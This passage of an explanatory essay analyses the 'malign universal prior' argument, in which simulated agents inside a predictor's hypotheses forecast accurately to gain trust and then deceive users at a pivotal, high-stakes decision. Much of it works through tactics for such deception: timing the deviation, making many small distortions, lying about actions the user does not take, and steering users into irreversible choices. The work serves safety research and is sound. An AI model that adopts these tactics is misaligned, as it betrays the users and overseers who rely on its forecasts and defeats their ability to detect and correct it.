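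The bound limits total loss from the first prediction onwards, so the defender is right that it is more than an asymptotic result. But it does not rule out malign hypotheses, as the critic points out. Predicting faithfully uses none of the loss the theorem allows, and if the truth has a complexity of 10,000 bits, one error at 99.9% confidence uses only about a thousandth of it. The population formula is more informative because it depends on the malign odds, but the theorem alone guarantees only that these odds are below 2^K, since M is at most 1 and w starts at 2^−K. The defender therefore needs a separate argument that the malign odds are small, or that a few bits of loss cannot do much harm.

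The defender also conceded that the guarantee covers only programs that can do nothing except output predictions. A program on a real computer might try to interfere with the hardware that runs it.

### A bound for neural networks

Modern AI systems are neural networks, whose outputs depend on many adjustable parameters. Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* derives a similar bound for an idealised way of training them. The learner averages over all settings of a network's parameters instead of over programs. It starts with equal weight on every point of a box that contains the allowed settings, and updates by Bayes' rule. At each step it receives an input, such as a picture, predicts a yes-or-no label, and then sees the correct label. Bushnaq assumes that some program that can use randomness generates the labels from the inputs, but makes no assumption about where the inputs come from.

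A single point in the box has no volume and therefore no weight of its own. The proof instead uses a region around a good setting θ*. The region contains every setting whose log loss is within ε bits of θ*'s for every possible input and either label. The fraction of the box that this region fills determines the complexity of θ*:

$$C(\theta^*,\epsilon)=-\log_2\frac{\text{volume of the region}}{\text{volume of the box}}$$

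After N labels, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total log loss}] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{total log loss of } \theta^*] + C(\theta^*,\epsilon) + N\epsilon$$

The proof follows the same steps as the one for Solomonoff induction. The learner's probability for all the labels is an average over the box, and discarding everything outside the region can only lower it. Inside the region, each setting loses at most ε bits more per label than θ* does, or at most Nε bits in total. The other term comes from the region's share of the box. A network in which many parameters hardly matter has a larger region around θ*, and so a lower complexity.

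In an invented example, suppose that a network has a million parameters, of which 100,000 matter, and that each of these must be set to within a thousandth of its range to meet a tolerance of 0.001 bits per label. Each contributes about 10 bits, so C is about a million bits. Over a billion labels, the tolerance adds another million. The learner's excess loss averages at most 0.002 bits per label, which is very good, but the total of two million bits would also allow about 200,000 errors made with 99.9% confidence.

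A smaller ε lowers Nε, but it also shrinks the region and so raises C. If C rises by one bit per relevant parameter whenever ε halves, the best ε is proportional to 1/N, and each doubling of the data adds about 100,000 bits to the bound in this example. Bushnaq leaves open whether C behaves like this in real networks. A critical commenter on *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch of the same project, points out more generally that with continuous parameters, the limit on total error grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. It is therefore not fixed for all time, unlike the K bits of Solomonoff induction. The growth would eventually stop on a real computer, which stores each parameter with finite precision.

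The bound remains valid when the distribution of the data changes. Bushnaq compares it with singular learning theory, the "SLT" of the title, which describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings can compute the same function. The main results of that theory assume that all inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, so two networks can count as close if they agree on average over that distribution. If the training pictures all show animals outdoors, two such networks might disagree completely about animals indoors. Bushnaq's region rules this out by requiring agreement on every input, which makes the region smaller and the complexity higher. If we know that some inputs will never occur, such as pictures above a certain brightness, we can leave them out and may get a tighter bound.

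The learner's first predictions after a change may still be bad. Settings that match θ* on every outdoor picture but differ from it indoors keep their weight until the first indoor labels arrive. They may hold most of the weight by then, as malign hypotheses may before a treacherous deviation. The bound limits the total loss they can cause from then on, as long as the learner keeps seeing correct labels and θ* itself predicts well indoors.

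It is also unclear whether the malign odds would be similar in a network and in the universal prior. Bushnaq conjectures that cut-off induction can do nearly as well as any given network, because a program can simulate the network. The converse, that a network can do nearly as well as cut-off induction, is probably false for arbitrary architectures, some of which cannot run general programs. It might hold for architectures that can, such as transformers (the design behind most language models) when they write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove this and found it harder than expected, because parameters the program does not use can still interfere with the computation.

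Even a proof would not cover the way people train networks. The bound assumes exact Bayesian updating over the whole box, whereas stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly adjusts a single setting to reduce its errors on recent examples. *Proof idea* calls it a "cheap bargain bin" approximation of Bayesian learning and mentions parity problems as a case where it fails. In a parity problem, the label indicates whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. With 100 input bits, there are 2^100 subsets. Each random example eliminates about half of the wrong ones, so a Bayesian learner needs little more than 100 examples. Gradient descent gets almost no information about how to improve its guess, because a guess that is wrong about even one bit of the subset does no better than chance.

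Training also produces a single network rather than a weighted average of hypotheses, so there may be no benign hypotheses that still carry weight when that network errs. Developers often fix the parameters before deployment, so later false predictions do not reduce the influence of the parameters that produced them.

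## The view that one well-timed error is enough

Simulators may need to mislead the inductor's users only once. If one decision matters more than all the others together, the simulators can predict faithfully for years, give a single false answer about that decision, and accept the loss of weight. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total error but not when it occurs.

Christiano's 2016 post describes the strategy in two stages. The simulators start by predicting accurately, so that they have weight wherever someone uses the inductor for an important decision. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano's phrase for this stage, "getting our foot in the door". At some later point they distort a prediction to serve their own aims, "spending some of their measure in the universal prior", where "measure" means weight. Weight is useless to simulators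 who only ever predict the truth, because the users would then act just as they would have without them.

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, describe the false predictions as well-timed "mistakes" that might lead people to build an AI that seizes control on the simulators' behalf. They reject Christiano's argument because they disagree about how much weight a predictor would give such hypotheses. They do not argue that a predictor would be safe if it gave most of its weight to one such hypothesis.

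Christiano also suspected that some simulators would have no plan to deviate and would predict accurately forever. They would do no harm, and their weight would add to the probability of the correct prediction whenever other simulators deviated.

### One malign hypothesis at odds of 1,023 to 1

Suppose the data are deterministic and only two hypotheses remain, the true one and a malign one with 1,023 times its weight. The true hypothesis then has 1/1,024 of the total weight, so the total error is at most 10 bits.

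For the next million steps, both hypotheses assign probability one to every bit that arrives, so neither incurs any loss, the odds stay at 1,023 to 1, and the inductor's forecasts are perfect.

The simulators then reach the question they have been waiting for. The right answer is 1, but the malign hypothesis predicts 0 with probability one. The inductor therefore gives 0 a probability of 1,023/1,024, or 99.9%, and the users act on that prediction. When the 1 arrives, the inductor's log loss is 10 bits. That observation rules out the malign hypothesis and leaves all the weight on the true one, so the inductor makes no further errors.

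The loss averages about a hundred-thousandth of a bit per prediction over the whole period. Judged by its average accuracy, the inductor would seem almost perfect both before and after the error.

Honest simulators, who never deviate, would lower the probability of the false answer. If a quarter of the malign hypothesis's weight belonged to them instead, the false answer would get about 75% and the loss would be 2 bits. If half did, the false answer would get 50% and the loss would be 1 bit.

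### When the data involve chance

As the previous section explained, when the data are random, a malign hypothesis's weight relative to the true hypothesis does not rise in expectation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) use another form of this property in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. One divided by the true hypothesis's posterior weight does not rise in expectation, so the true hypothesis very probably stays among those with substantial weight.

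A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post about the same paper, raised this point by imagining malign hypotheses that mimic the truth until it no longer affects the predictions, and then all deviate together. The reply, apparently from Cohen, was that a quantity that does not rise in expectation leaves no obvious way to push the truth out. This is a good answer to the idea that a malign hypothesis can gain an advantage just by waiting. But one that already has odds of 1,023 to 1 only needs to keep them, which it can do by copying the true probabilities.

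A malign hypothesis also loses less weight for a false forecast when the event is random. Suppose the important event is a fair coin flip, and the malign hypothesis gives heads a probability of 99.9%. If heads comes up, the hypothesis nearly doubles its odds, to about 2,044 to 1, and if tails comes up, its odds fall to about 2 to 1. On average it loses 4 bits of log-odds, but half the time the simulators mislead the users and their hypothesis gains weight. Nobody could tell from the outcome alone that the forecast was dishonest.

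### Unequal stakes

Log loss depends on how confident an error was, not on its consequences. A 99.9% confident error adds about 10 bits to the total loss, whether it concerns tomorrow's weather or the safety of a nuclear reactor.

Hutter extended the theory from errors to losses. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the example of someone who uses a weather forecast to choose between an umbrella and sunglasses. The loss is 1 for wearing sunglasses in the rain, 0.3 for carrying an umbrella in the rain, 0.1 for carrying one in the sun, and 0 for wearing sunglasses in the sun. The theory covers any such table with a largest possible loss, which Hutter rescales to 1. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* shows that if the data are deterministic and every outcome has some action with zero loss, the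 total loss over all time is at most 2 ln(1/w). Multiplying this bound by the largest possible loss converts it back to dollars or lives.

A simple version of the calculation shows the difficulty. Let a user name the bit that the inductor considers more likely, and let s_t be the stake at step t, the amount that a wrong answer costs. Let e_t be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With deterministic data, every wrong answer uses at least one bit of the budget B, so

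$$\sum_t s_t e_t \;\le\; s_{\max}\sum_t e_t \;\le\; s_{\max}\cdot B$$

The guarantee is the error budget times the largest stake.

Suppose a thousand queries each have a stake of 1 and one more has a stake of 1,000,000, for a total of 1,001,000. With a budget of 10 bits, the formula limits the loss to 10,000,000, and Hutter's more general bound limits it to about 13,900,000. Both limits exceed the total stake. Counting the errors directly gives a limit slightly below the total stake. The user can make at most ten errors, and only one of them can fall on the large query, so the worst-case loss is 1,000,009.

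The loss depends almost entirely on where the errors fall. Ten errors on ordinary queries lose 10, while a single error at a random query loses 1,000 on average. If that error falls on the large query, the loss is 1,000,000, or 99.9% of the total at stake, even though the user has answered 99.9% of the queries correctly. An ordinary false hypothesis might also fail on the large query, but only by chance. Simulators who can recognise that query make the expected loss a thousand times higher than it would be for an error at a random query.

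This is why they would choose rare and important queries. A false answer reduces their weight by the same amount wherever they give it, so they gain the most by giving it where the stakes are highest. Ordinary queries also give users no warning, since testing a thousand of them would reveal no difference between the malign hypothesis and the true one.

Cohen and colleagues think that a single cap on losses describes real dangers poorly. They argue that people tolerate some events with a one in ten chance of happening but keep devastating ones below 1%, and that an event a careful person would almost never allow may be worse still. A rise in probability from one in a billion to 1% should therefore worry us far more than a rise from 1% to 2%. Without some cap on losses, the error budget multiplied by the largest stake is infinite, however small the budget.

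Users can improve the guarantee by breaking up the large decision. Suppose they replace the query worth 1,000,000 with a thousand queries worth 1,000 each, and learn the result of each before asking the next. The total at stake is unchanged, but ten errors can now cause a loss of at most 10,000. A single false answer would also expose the malign hypothesis after a loss of only 1,000. Some decisions can't be divided this way, and simulators would have reason to wait for one.

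### How long to wait

Early in the data, waiting increases the simulators' influence. Suppose the truth has a complexity of 100 bits and the malign hypothesis one of 90. The malign hypothesis starts with about 1,000 times as much weight as the truth, but both have a negligible share of the average because many simpler hypotheses have not yet failed. A false answer at this stage would destroy the malign hypothesis and hardly change the forecast. As the data eliminate the other hypotheses, the malign hypothesis keeps its 1,000-to-1 advantage over the truth, and its share of the average rises to about 99.9%.

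From then on, waiting longer adds no weight on average, and its only benefit is the chance of a better opportunity. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough for simulators to favour it. Suppose these decisions have a stake of 1,000,000, all others have a stake of 1, and the users have a one in a thousand chance of abandoning the inductor after each query. The simulators then have about an even chance of reaching an important decision, so waiting for one is worth about 500,000 to them, compared with 1 for deviating immediately.

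When the important decision arrives, they should deviate unless they expect a sufficiently larger one later. A later decision of the same size would be worth only about half as much to them, because the users might abandon the inductor first. An even chance of reaching a decision worth 3,000,000, for example, would justify waiting.

Two other factors limit how long a malign hypothesis can wait before deviating. Its predictions must be very accurate in the meantime, because if they are worse than the true hypothesis's by a thousandth of a bit per step, it loses a 10-bit advantage in about 10,000 steps. Good opportunities may also become less frequent. Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, assumes that pivotal moments have short descriptions. Fewer than 2^20 moments, or about a million, can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so such moments must become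 rarer in a long enough sequence.

If the stakes doubled every year and the users had a 60% chance of keeping the inductor for another year, each further year of waiting would multiply the expected gain from deviating by 1.2. Simulators who maximised that gain would wait forever and do no harm. It would be unwise to rely on this, because real users have only so much to lose. At some point the stakes stop growing, and the simulators do best to deviate then.

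Participants in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* also expected a malign model to wait a long time before deviating. One of them, apparently Christiano, thought that a competent malign model would err less than once in any feasible amount of training. Cohen seems to have agreed that some steps matter more than others because a false prediction at those steps affects the world more. If they are right, even a very long record of correct predictions is weak evidence against a planned deviation.

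### Smaller and repeated distortions

A malign hypothesis can distort a prediction without being ruled out. In the example with odds of 1,023 to 1, the simulators could give the wrong bit a probability of one half. The hypothesis would lose one bit of weight, and its odds would fall only to about 511 to 1. The simulators could then do the same again. The table shows approximately how much weight a hypothesis would lose through various distortions.

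| True probability of the event | Probability the inductor gives it | Average loss each time | Number that 10 bits pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 10 bits | 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.19 bits | 51 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.0145 bits | 690 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.029 bits | 340 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.0072 bits | 1,380 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.00029 bits | 34,650 |

Whether a partial distortion is enough depends on the decision. With Hutter's losses for umbrellas and sunglasses, carrying an umbrella is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 1/8. To make someone carry one on a day that is certain to be dry, the simulators need only raise the forecast from 0 to 1/8, which uses 0.19 bits. To make someone leave it at home on a day when rain is certain, they must lower the forecast from 1 to 1/8, which uses 3 bits. Ten bits are therefore enough for 51 false alarms but only three false reassurances.

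The difference grows with the severity of the danger. If users take precautions whenever the risk of a disaster exceeds one in a thousand, a false alarm adds little more than a thousandth of a bit of log loss, while hiding a certain disaster adds almost 10 bits. Even simulators with very little weight can trigger a false alarm. Suppose a precaution means a loss of 1 and the disaster a loss of 10,000,000. Anyone who minimises expected loss will take the precaution if the risk is above one in ten million. A malign hypothesis with one millionth of the true hypothesis's weight can raise the predicted risk above that threshold by predicting the disaster with certainty. The inductor's log loss is tiny at these odds, but that does not guarantee a correct decision when the possible losses are so unequal.

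Small distortions of random events are harder to detect. If the simulators move a fair coin's probability to 0.55, they lose an average of 0.0072 bits per flip, so they can do it about 1,380 times before their odds fall from 1,023 to 1 to roughly even. The actual number varies a lot with luck. After 1,380 flips, the standard deviation of their total loss is more than 5 bits, so their odds may still be 40 to 1 or may be well below even.

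These shifts can do more total harm than a few outright errors. Suppose a user can bet on each flip, risking $11 to win $9. The bet is worth taking only if the probability of winning is above 55%, and on a fair coin it loses $1 on average. With 10 bits of error, the simulators can raise the forecast to just above 55% about 1,380 times, so a user who accepts each bet loses about $1,380. With deterministic data, the same 10 bits would allow at most ten wrong answers, which would lose $110 at $11 each. So if the stakes are all similar, simulators who wanted to cause losses would do better to make many small shifts to forecasts of uncertain events. They need one large error mainly when a single decision has far higher stakes than the rest.

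The theory permits this because it limits the sum of the squared differences in probability. The sum of the unsquared differences has no fixed limit and, according to Hutter, can grow in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. In the table, 340 shifts of ten percentage points add up to 34 in units of probability, while 34,650 shifts of one point add up to about 346.

Many users would lose very little from such shifts, because a small change in the forecast alters a decision only when the options already look almost equally good. But the simulators may gain a great deal. For instance, a government might be almost indifferent between two sites for a laboratory, while the simulators care very much which one it picks.

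The risk also depends on whether the user acts on the most likely answer or draws one at random according to the forecast, as a program that imitates a person might do. Suppose each step has one right answer, which the program learns afterwards. The chance that every answer drawn is right is the product of the probabilities the inductor gave to the right answers, which equals 2 to the power of minus its total log loss in bits. With a bound of 10 bits, the chance of at least one wrong answer can reach 99.9%. The simulators can bring this about by giving a wrong answer 99.9% in one forecast, or 1% in each of about 690 forecasts, none of which would look alarming on its own.

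### Predictions about actions not taken

All of these penalties apply only if the inductor is later given the actual outcome. When people use predictions to choose between actions, they usually see only the result of the action they chose.

Suppose a user asks every day what each of two actions would lead to. Action A would actually bring a profit of $100, and action B a profit of $60. The malign hypothesis predicts B correctly but says that A would lose $1,000. The odds are 1,023 to 1 in its favor, so the user relies on its forecast and chooses B. The profit is $60, as predicted, so the malign hypothesis loses no weight and can repeat the false prediction the next day. After 10,000 days, the user has made $400,000 less than they would have by always choosing A.

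The trick works only for options the simulators want the user to avoid. If they claimed that B would bring $200, the user would choose B, receive $60, and expose them at once. In the 2025 exchange about error bounds under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, the critic mentions false predictions about unlikely choices as an alternative to waiting for the right moment. A participant in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* likewise says that each malign model errs once in plain prediction, but that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, the model can err repeatedly about actions the system does not take.

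Occasional experiments restore some protection. If the user ignores the forecast and tries A on a random 1% of days, the false prediction goes undetected for about 100 days on average and costs the user about $4,000 in missed profit. The timing of the experiments must be unpredictable, or the simulators could tell the truth on those days alone. The possible harm must also be small enough to risk. Simulators can discourage experiments by predicting that A would be catastrophic instead of merely unprofitable, because a careful user would not try an action that might kill everyone, even once in a hundred days.

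A similar gap arises when a program learns to imitate a person. In Cohen and colleagues' system, the weights on hypotheses change only at steps where the person chooses the action. When the program acts alone, it doesn't learn what the person would have done, so a hypothesis that was wrong about this loses no weight. Any protection against a harmful action at such a step therefore has to work before the program acts.

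### Decisions that end observation or correction

Hutter's loss bounds assume that the user's actions do not affect the data. This assumption is reasonable for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, since the decision does not affect the weather. The assumption fails for a decision that changes the data the inductor receives next or determines whether anyone will consult the inductor again.

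In the dice betting game discussed earlier, a player could recover from every extra error by playing long enough. Cohen and colleagues point out that earlier theoretical work on imitation made a similar assumption, because it studied tasks that restart after each attempt. They compare a learner driver who gets a new car after every crash with one who has "only one car to burn". An error rate that eventually falls to zero is of little use to the second driver if the first serious error ends the driving.

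The same applies when a user of the inductor makes an irreversible decision. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of someone who asks which program to write and run next. If the simulators' answer leads the user to run a program that serves the simulators, they no longer need any weight in the inductor. If the user later observes that the answer was false, the inductor will reduce the malign hypothesis's weight to nothing, but the program will already be running. If the program prevents the user from making that observation or consulting the inductor again, the hypothesis won't even lose its weight.

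Commenters under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disputed whether one well-timed error is enough. One commenter imagined simulators who promise the user a large reward for cooperation. Someone, apparently Wyeth, replied that the user would learn the truth as soon as the reward failed to appear. The commenter objected that the user might have to do something irreversible before the reward was due, such as handing over all power, so that "it may be too late".

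The objection is correct about the order of events, and the theorem doesn't address it, because weights change only after an outcome arrives. Another concession in the reply is that threats could stay credible for longer than promises. A user who obeys a threat never finds out whether the simulators would have carried it out, so the threat is another prediction about what would follow an action the user didn't take. A promise, by contrast, either comes true or fails once the user has done what the simulators wanted.

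## Does planning to deviate make a hypothesis less probable?

The harm from one false answer depends on the odds of the malign hypothesis against the true one when the decisive query arrives. At 1,023 to 1 in favor of the malign hypothesis, the simulators control the forecast, and at one in a million they can do little beyond raising false alarms. The odds don't change while the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so they depend mainly on the lengths of the two programs. Does a program that leads to a deviation have to be longer than one that doesn't?

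Giving the inductor more data before asking it anything would not solve the problem, because that data has no effect on a hypothesis that agrees with the truth until the questions start. In a review under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the researcher John Wentworth argues instead that the problem must go away with enough such data, though nobody can compute how much is enough.

### A program that contains the date of its deviation

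Xu discusses an objection called "malign implies complex". According to this objection, a program that predicts the first N bits correctly and then becomes malign must be strictly more complex than one that never switches, so honest predictors will dominate.

Planning to deviate makes a hypothesis much less probable if its program has a fixed switching date. Adding the instruction "reverse the prediction at step N" to the program for the true hypothesis takes K(N) bits for the number, plus a constant for the instruction, say 10 bits. If N has a 20-bit description, the new program is 30 bits longer and has about a billionth of the truth's weight. Even with one such program for every possible date, their combined weight is at most 1/1,024 of the truth's, because the quantities 2^−K(N) sum to at most one over all N. Only the programs with the right date affect the decisive query.

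Even so, "strictly more complicated" is too strong, because the false hypothesis can be simpler than the true one. Reversing the same prediction twice restores the original, so the complexities of the two hypotheses differ by at most 30 bits in either direction. If the true sequence is all 0s except for a single 1 at step N, for example, the false hypothesis "0s forever" has a shorter program.

The same trick limits the simulators' advantage at any single bit. For each malign hypothesis that predicts the wrong bit at step N, another program runs it and reverses that one prediction. This second program has the same record up to step N, is at most 30 bits longer, and gives the right answer. The odds against the right bit therefore cannot exceed about a billion to one, however large the malign odds are. Odds near that limit would still produce a confident error. The limit is weaker for a long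 answer, such as the text of a computer program, because it applies to one bit at a time and the correction could itself be very long.

### Agents who choose the date themselves

Xu replies that the objection wrongly assumes the program contains the switch. The program specifies only a universe and a rule for reading the output. The agents who evolve there work out for themselves that they should predict well first and exert influence later, so their plan does not make the program longer.

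Suppose the universe takes 100 bits to specify, and its inhabitants deviate at step 1,000,003 because a government then asks whether a new reactor is safe. The number 1,000,003 appears nowhere in the program. A version in which the same inhabitants never deviate would need an added instruction to overrule them, so the honest version would be longer.

Xu's reply still leaves a small penalty for deviating, because some civilisations that could deviate would choose not to. If those that deviate have half the group's total weight, the penalty is one bit.

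The civilisations that stay honest also lower the probability of the false answer, but only if many universes have similar weights. If one universe's program is several bits shorter than all the others, the forecast depends on what that universe's inhabitants decide.

The reply shows that a universe of capable agents needs few extra bits, or none, to produce a deviation. But the malign hypothesis still has to specify that universe and its output rule, which might take a much longer program than the shortest one for the true hypothesis.

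### Whether the part that computes the truth is shorter

Cohen made a stronger version of the objection in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. To predict well, a malign hypothesis must compute the truth, and it must also decide when and how to depart from it. The part that computes the truth is itself a hypothesis, and Cohen thought it must be simpler than the whole. This argument applies even if the agents choose when to deviate themselves, because it compares the malign program with one of its own parts.

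Christiano answered that a part of a program can take more bits to specify than the whole. A short program can list every string of a million bits, although almost every one of those strings needs about a million bits on its own. The list doesn't predict anything, so this example only disproves the general principle that a part never takes more bits than the whole. Christiano's more relevant example is a program that runs a second program, then runs its output as a third. If the truth is a simulation of a person, the third program might be very long, while the process that finds it is short.

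Xu illustrates such a detour with a toy programming language that is like Python, except that every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. Python's exec command runs text in quotation marks as a program, and using it for the same task takes 66. A program with a thousand letters would shrink from about 10,000 characters to little more than 1,000. Nearly every shortest program would therefore use exec and bypass any safety features in the outer language. Xu suggests that a universe of agents could play the role of exec in the universal prior.

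Cohen could reply that an honest program could use any method the agents use to find the truth. Christiano anticipated this reply and called it the main point in dispute. If the reply always held, the simplest hypothesis would already be safe, and no special defence against malign hypotheses would be necessary.

Suppose the simulators work out an honest forecast before they decide what to output. Another program could run the same universe and read this private forecast instead. The two programs would differ in length only by the difference between their reading rules. If the private forecast takes 5 more bits to locate, the malign program is at most 5 bits shorter than the shortest honest one. But the difference might be hundreds of bits, because the simulators have a reason to make their output easy to find and no such reason to do the same for their private calculations.

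To establish the objection in general, Cohen would need a way to turn any malign program into an honest one of about the same length. Christiano needs only one malign program that is sufficiently shorter than every program for the truth. Neither proved his case in the discussion.

Cohen also argued that if a malign hypothesis usually beats the truth, then a second malign hypothesis should beat the first on data generated by the first, and so on without end. Christiano replied that the first one wins because its agents replace a bad simplicity prior with a better one, and that there is no reason for the same improvement to happen twice. This seems a good answer, though it assumes that the agents' prior is better by more bits than it takes to specify the agents.

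Christiano's *Open question* describes a search for an algorithm that has predicted well, which instead finds an agent who predicts well only because good predictors survive. A related question is whether the smallest circuit for a task could include such an agent's scheming, given that a circuit's size limits how much computation it can do. Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* argues that the smallest circuit could be deceptive, under two conditions. If the fastest way to do some natural tasks is to use machine learning to find a good policy, and this learning leads to deception on at least one task, then the smallest circuit for some natural task is deceptive. Both conditions could be false, but if they hold, removing the deceptive part and keeping the useful part does not always give a smaller circuit.

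A small difference in length can make one hypothesis far more probable than another. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano considered hypotheses a trillion bits long and thought the honest one could easily need 100 bits more than the malign one. This is a difference of one part in ten billion, but it would give odds of about 10^30 to 1 in favor of the malign hypothesis. Christiano assigned significant probability to odds at least that large.

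### Cohen's estimates in bits

In another exchange with Christiano in 2021, Cohen estimated how many bits each step of the malign-prior argument requires. The alternative was a program that searches possible worlds directly for data that matter to decision-makers and samples from what it finds. Such a program doesn't need agents who could plan a deviation.

| What the program must specify | Range in bits | Point estimate |
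|---|---|---|
| A universe in which agents emerge | 10–50 | 18 |
| An output that has not started before they can control it | 10–30 | 18 |
| Agents who guess correctly how to control the output | 18–150 | 40 |
| Agents who decide to reproduce data that matter elsewhere | 8–35 | 15 |
| Agents who decide to deviate | 1–12 | 5 |
| **Sum of these steps** | 47–277 | 96 |
| **Direct search for data that matter** | 18–100 | 30 |

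Cohen was 50% confident that each range contained the point estimate he would reach after an hour's work. Both programs would also have to pick one camera from all the important sources of data. This takes the same number of bits for both, so it does not affect the comparison.

By the point estimates, the malign program is 66 bits longer, and the malign odds are about one in 70 billion billion. Even on Cohen's figures, the decision to deviate adds only 5 of those bits, and without them the odds would still be about one in two billion billion. The correct guess about the output adds the most bits.

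The ranges are wide enough to reverse the result. Cohen expected the errors to be correlated, so if one figure was too high, the others probably were too. If every figure is at the bottom of its range, the malign program is 29 bits longer, and the odds in its favour are about one in 500 million. But if the agents' steps are at the bottom of their ranges and the direct search is at the top of its range, the malign program is 53 bits shorter, and the odds in its favour are about nine million billion to one.

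A user should therefore not treat one in 70 billion billion as the chance that simulators control the forecast. If the true difference in length follows a normal distribution with a mean of 66 bits and a standard deviation of 40, there is about a 5% chance that the malign program is shorter, and in half of those cases it is shorter by more than 12 bits. Almost all of the risk comes from uncertainty about the estimate.

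Christiano objected to how Cohen divided the steps. The last two steps together imply that about one civilisation in a million tries to influence predictors and then deviates, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible. He also wanted to replace the first three steps with a program that searches many worlds for signals that agents have deliberately created, and to compare the new total with the direct search. Agents can choose signals that are easy to find, but nobody designs important decisions that way.

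Cohen agreed that this would save a significant number of bits. He tentatively guessed that a search for signals and a search for important data would differ by no more than 8 to 15 bits. Suppose the search for signals takes 22 bits, 8 fewer than the direct search. Adding 15 bits for the decision to reproduce important data and 5 for the decision to deviate brings the malign program to 42 bits. That is 12 bits longer than the direct search, so its odds relative to the direct search are one to 4,096.

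But Christiano argued that most of the 15 bits were unnecessary, because a program that looks for deliberate signals has already selected civilisations that want to send them. Without these bits, the malign program takes 27 bits, which makes it the shorter of the two and favours it by 8 to 1. Counting this one step separately therefore changes the odds by a factor of more than 30,000.

### Sampling important data without agents

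Cohen and Hutter developed the direct alternative further in a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*. They compare three explanations of data about human behaviour. The first describes how the Earth works and where on it the data come from. The second defines an important and exploitable world, picks out the Earth from all such worlds, and then gives the location of the data. The third is the same as the second, except that it describes intelligent beings who temporarily broadcast samples from these worlds.

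Cohen and Hutter claim that the second explanation is much simpler than the third. A program without any beings could sample directly from whatever distribution the beings use. It would make the same predictions up to the decisive query and would not deviate there.

Their argument also counters Christiano's point that a camera takes many bits to locate. Suppose there are 2^200 places from which a program could read bits, and 2^120 of them supply data for important decisions. A program that starts from physics alone needs 200 bits to pick out the camera. Simulators who consider only the important places need 120, or 80 fewer. But a direct program can also consider only the important places if it includes a definition of "important". Both then need the 120 bits, so the odds depend on whether defining importance takes more bits than specifying agents who discover it.

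Vanessa Kosoy, who also reviewed *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, thinks the malign hypotheses have an astronomical advantage because they explain many bits that the true hypothesis does not. A hypothesis about simulators who target important observers explains why the data come from one observer and not another, which a theory of physics does not explain. If Cohen and Hutter are right, an honest hypothesis can explain most of the same bits.

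Christiano had already considered a direct program in 2016 and expected it to be longer than one that describes a universe of agents. To find the decisions someone would make with the universal prior, a direct program would have to describe that prior, and even a simple interpreter for a programming language is much more complicated than the simplest universes. The program for a universe of agents can omit this description because the agents work it out. Cohen replied that the agents' universe has similar overhead, because any universe that supports advanced agents must also support general computation, so simple computations might arise in it as readily as simple life does.

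It is hard to say who is right. "Important to someone who makes decisions" is a short phrase in English because English speakers already know what people and decisions are. A program has to contain these ideas or run a process that produces them, such as evolution in a simple universe. On the other hand, the agents must also want to carry out the plan. Cohen and Hutter say that intelligence alone does not imply this, and that the agents would need to be unconcerned about futility, expense and having no way to check whether they succeeded.

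They add that if the third explanation were simpler than the second, we should believe it about our own world too, and conclude that something like Descartes' demon has been supplying our observations. This argument will persuade readers who are sure a good prior would not favour such a demon, but it is less effective against Christiano, who complains that the universal prior may be bad.

### An average over many users

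Christiano also argued that the simulators' weight tends to grow with the data. Let q be the probability distribution over the data that people, in any universe, feed to the universal prior when they use it for an important decision. No other distribution has a lower expected log loss, averaged over all these users, because their data come from q. Simulators who reproduce q should therefore gain weight on average.

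This is compatible with the earlier result that a malign hypothesis's weight relative to the truth does not rise in expectation. That expectation is an average over the data that one user might see, given one true hypothesis. Christiano also averages over users, and the true hypothesis varies with the user.

Suppose there are 1,024 users, each identified by the first ten bits of their data. The simulators' program is 20 bits long and gives every user equal probability. The true hypothesis for any one user takes 40 bits, of which 30 describe the whole group and 10 pick out the user. The malign odds therefore start at 2^20, or about a million to one.

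The simulators lose 10 bits on each user's first ten observations, because they gave that user's identifying string a probability of only 1/1,024. The user's true hypothesis loses none, so the odds in favor of the malign hypothesis fall to 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and stay there as long as the simulators predict faithfully.

For all 1,024 users, the simulators' weight has thus fallen relative to that of the true hypothesis, as we would expect from the earlier result. But each of these true hypotheses is right for only one user and ruled out for the other 1,023, so the simulators do better than any one of them when averaged over the users. The simulators' share of the inductor's total weight can also rise for every user, because the data eliminate many other hypotheses that started with more weight.

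Christiano's claim is therefore correct for simulators who reproduce q, but it shows only that they can cover many users without falling hopelessly behind the truth, not that they gain on it. They lose 10 bits while the data identify the user they are predicting, and the true hypothesis includes the same 10 bits in its program. The remaining difference is between the simulators' 20 bits and the 30 bits the true hypothesis uses to describe the group. If Cohen and Hutter's direct program could describe the group in 15 bits, the true hypothesis would take 25 bits instead of 40, and the odds of the malign hypothesis against the true one after the ten observations would be 1 to 32.

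Cohen accepted that weight would grow in this way, but only for simulators who succeed in making their output resemble the right data. Cohen argued that these simulators have little weight to begin with, because they would first have to know which part of their universe the program reads.

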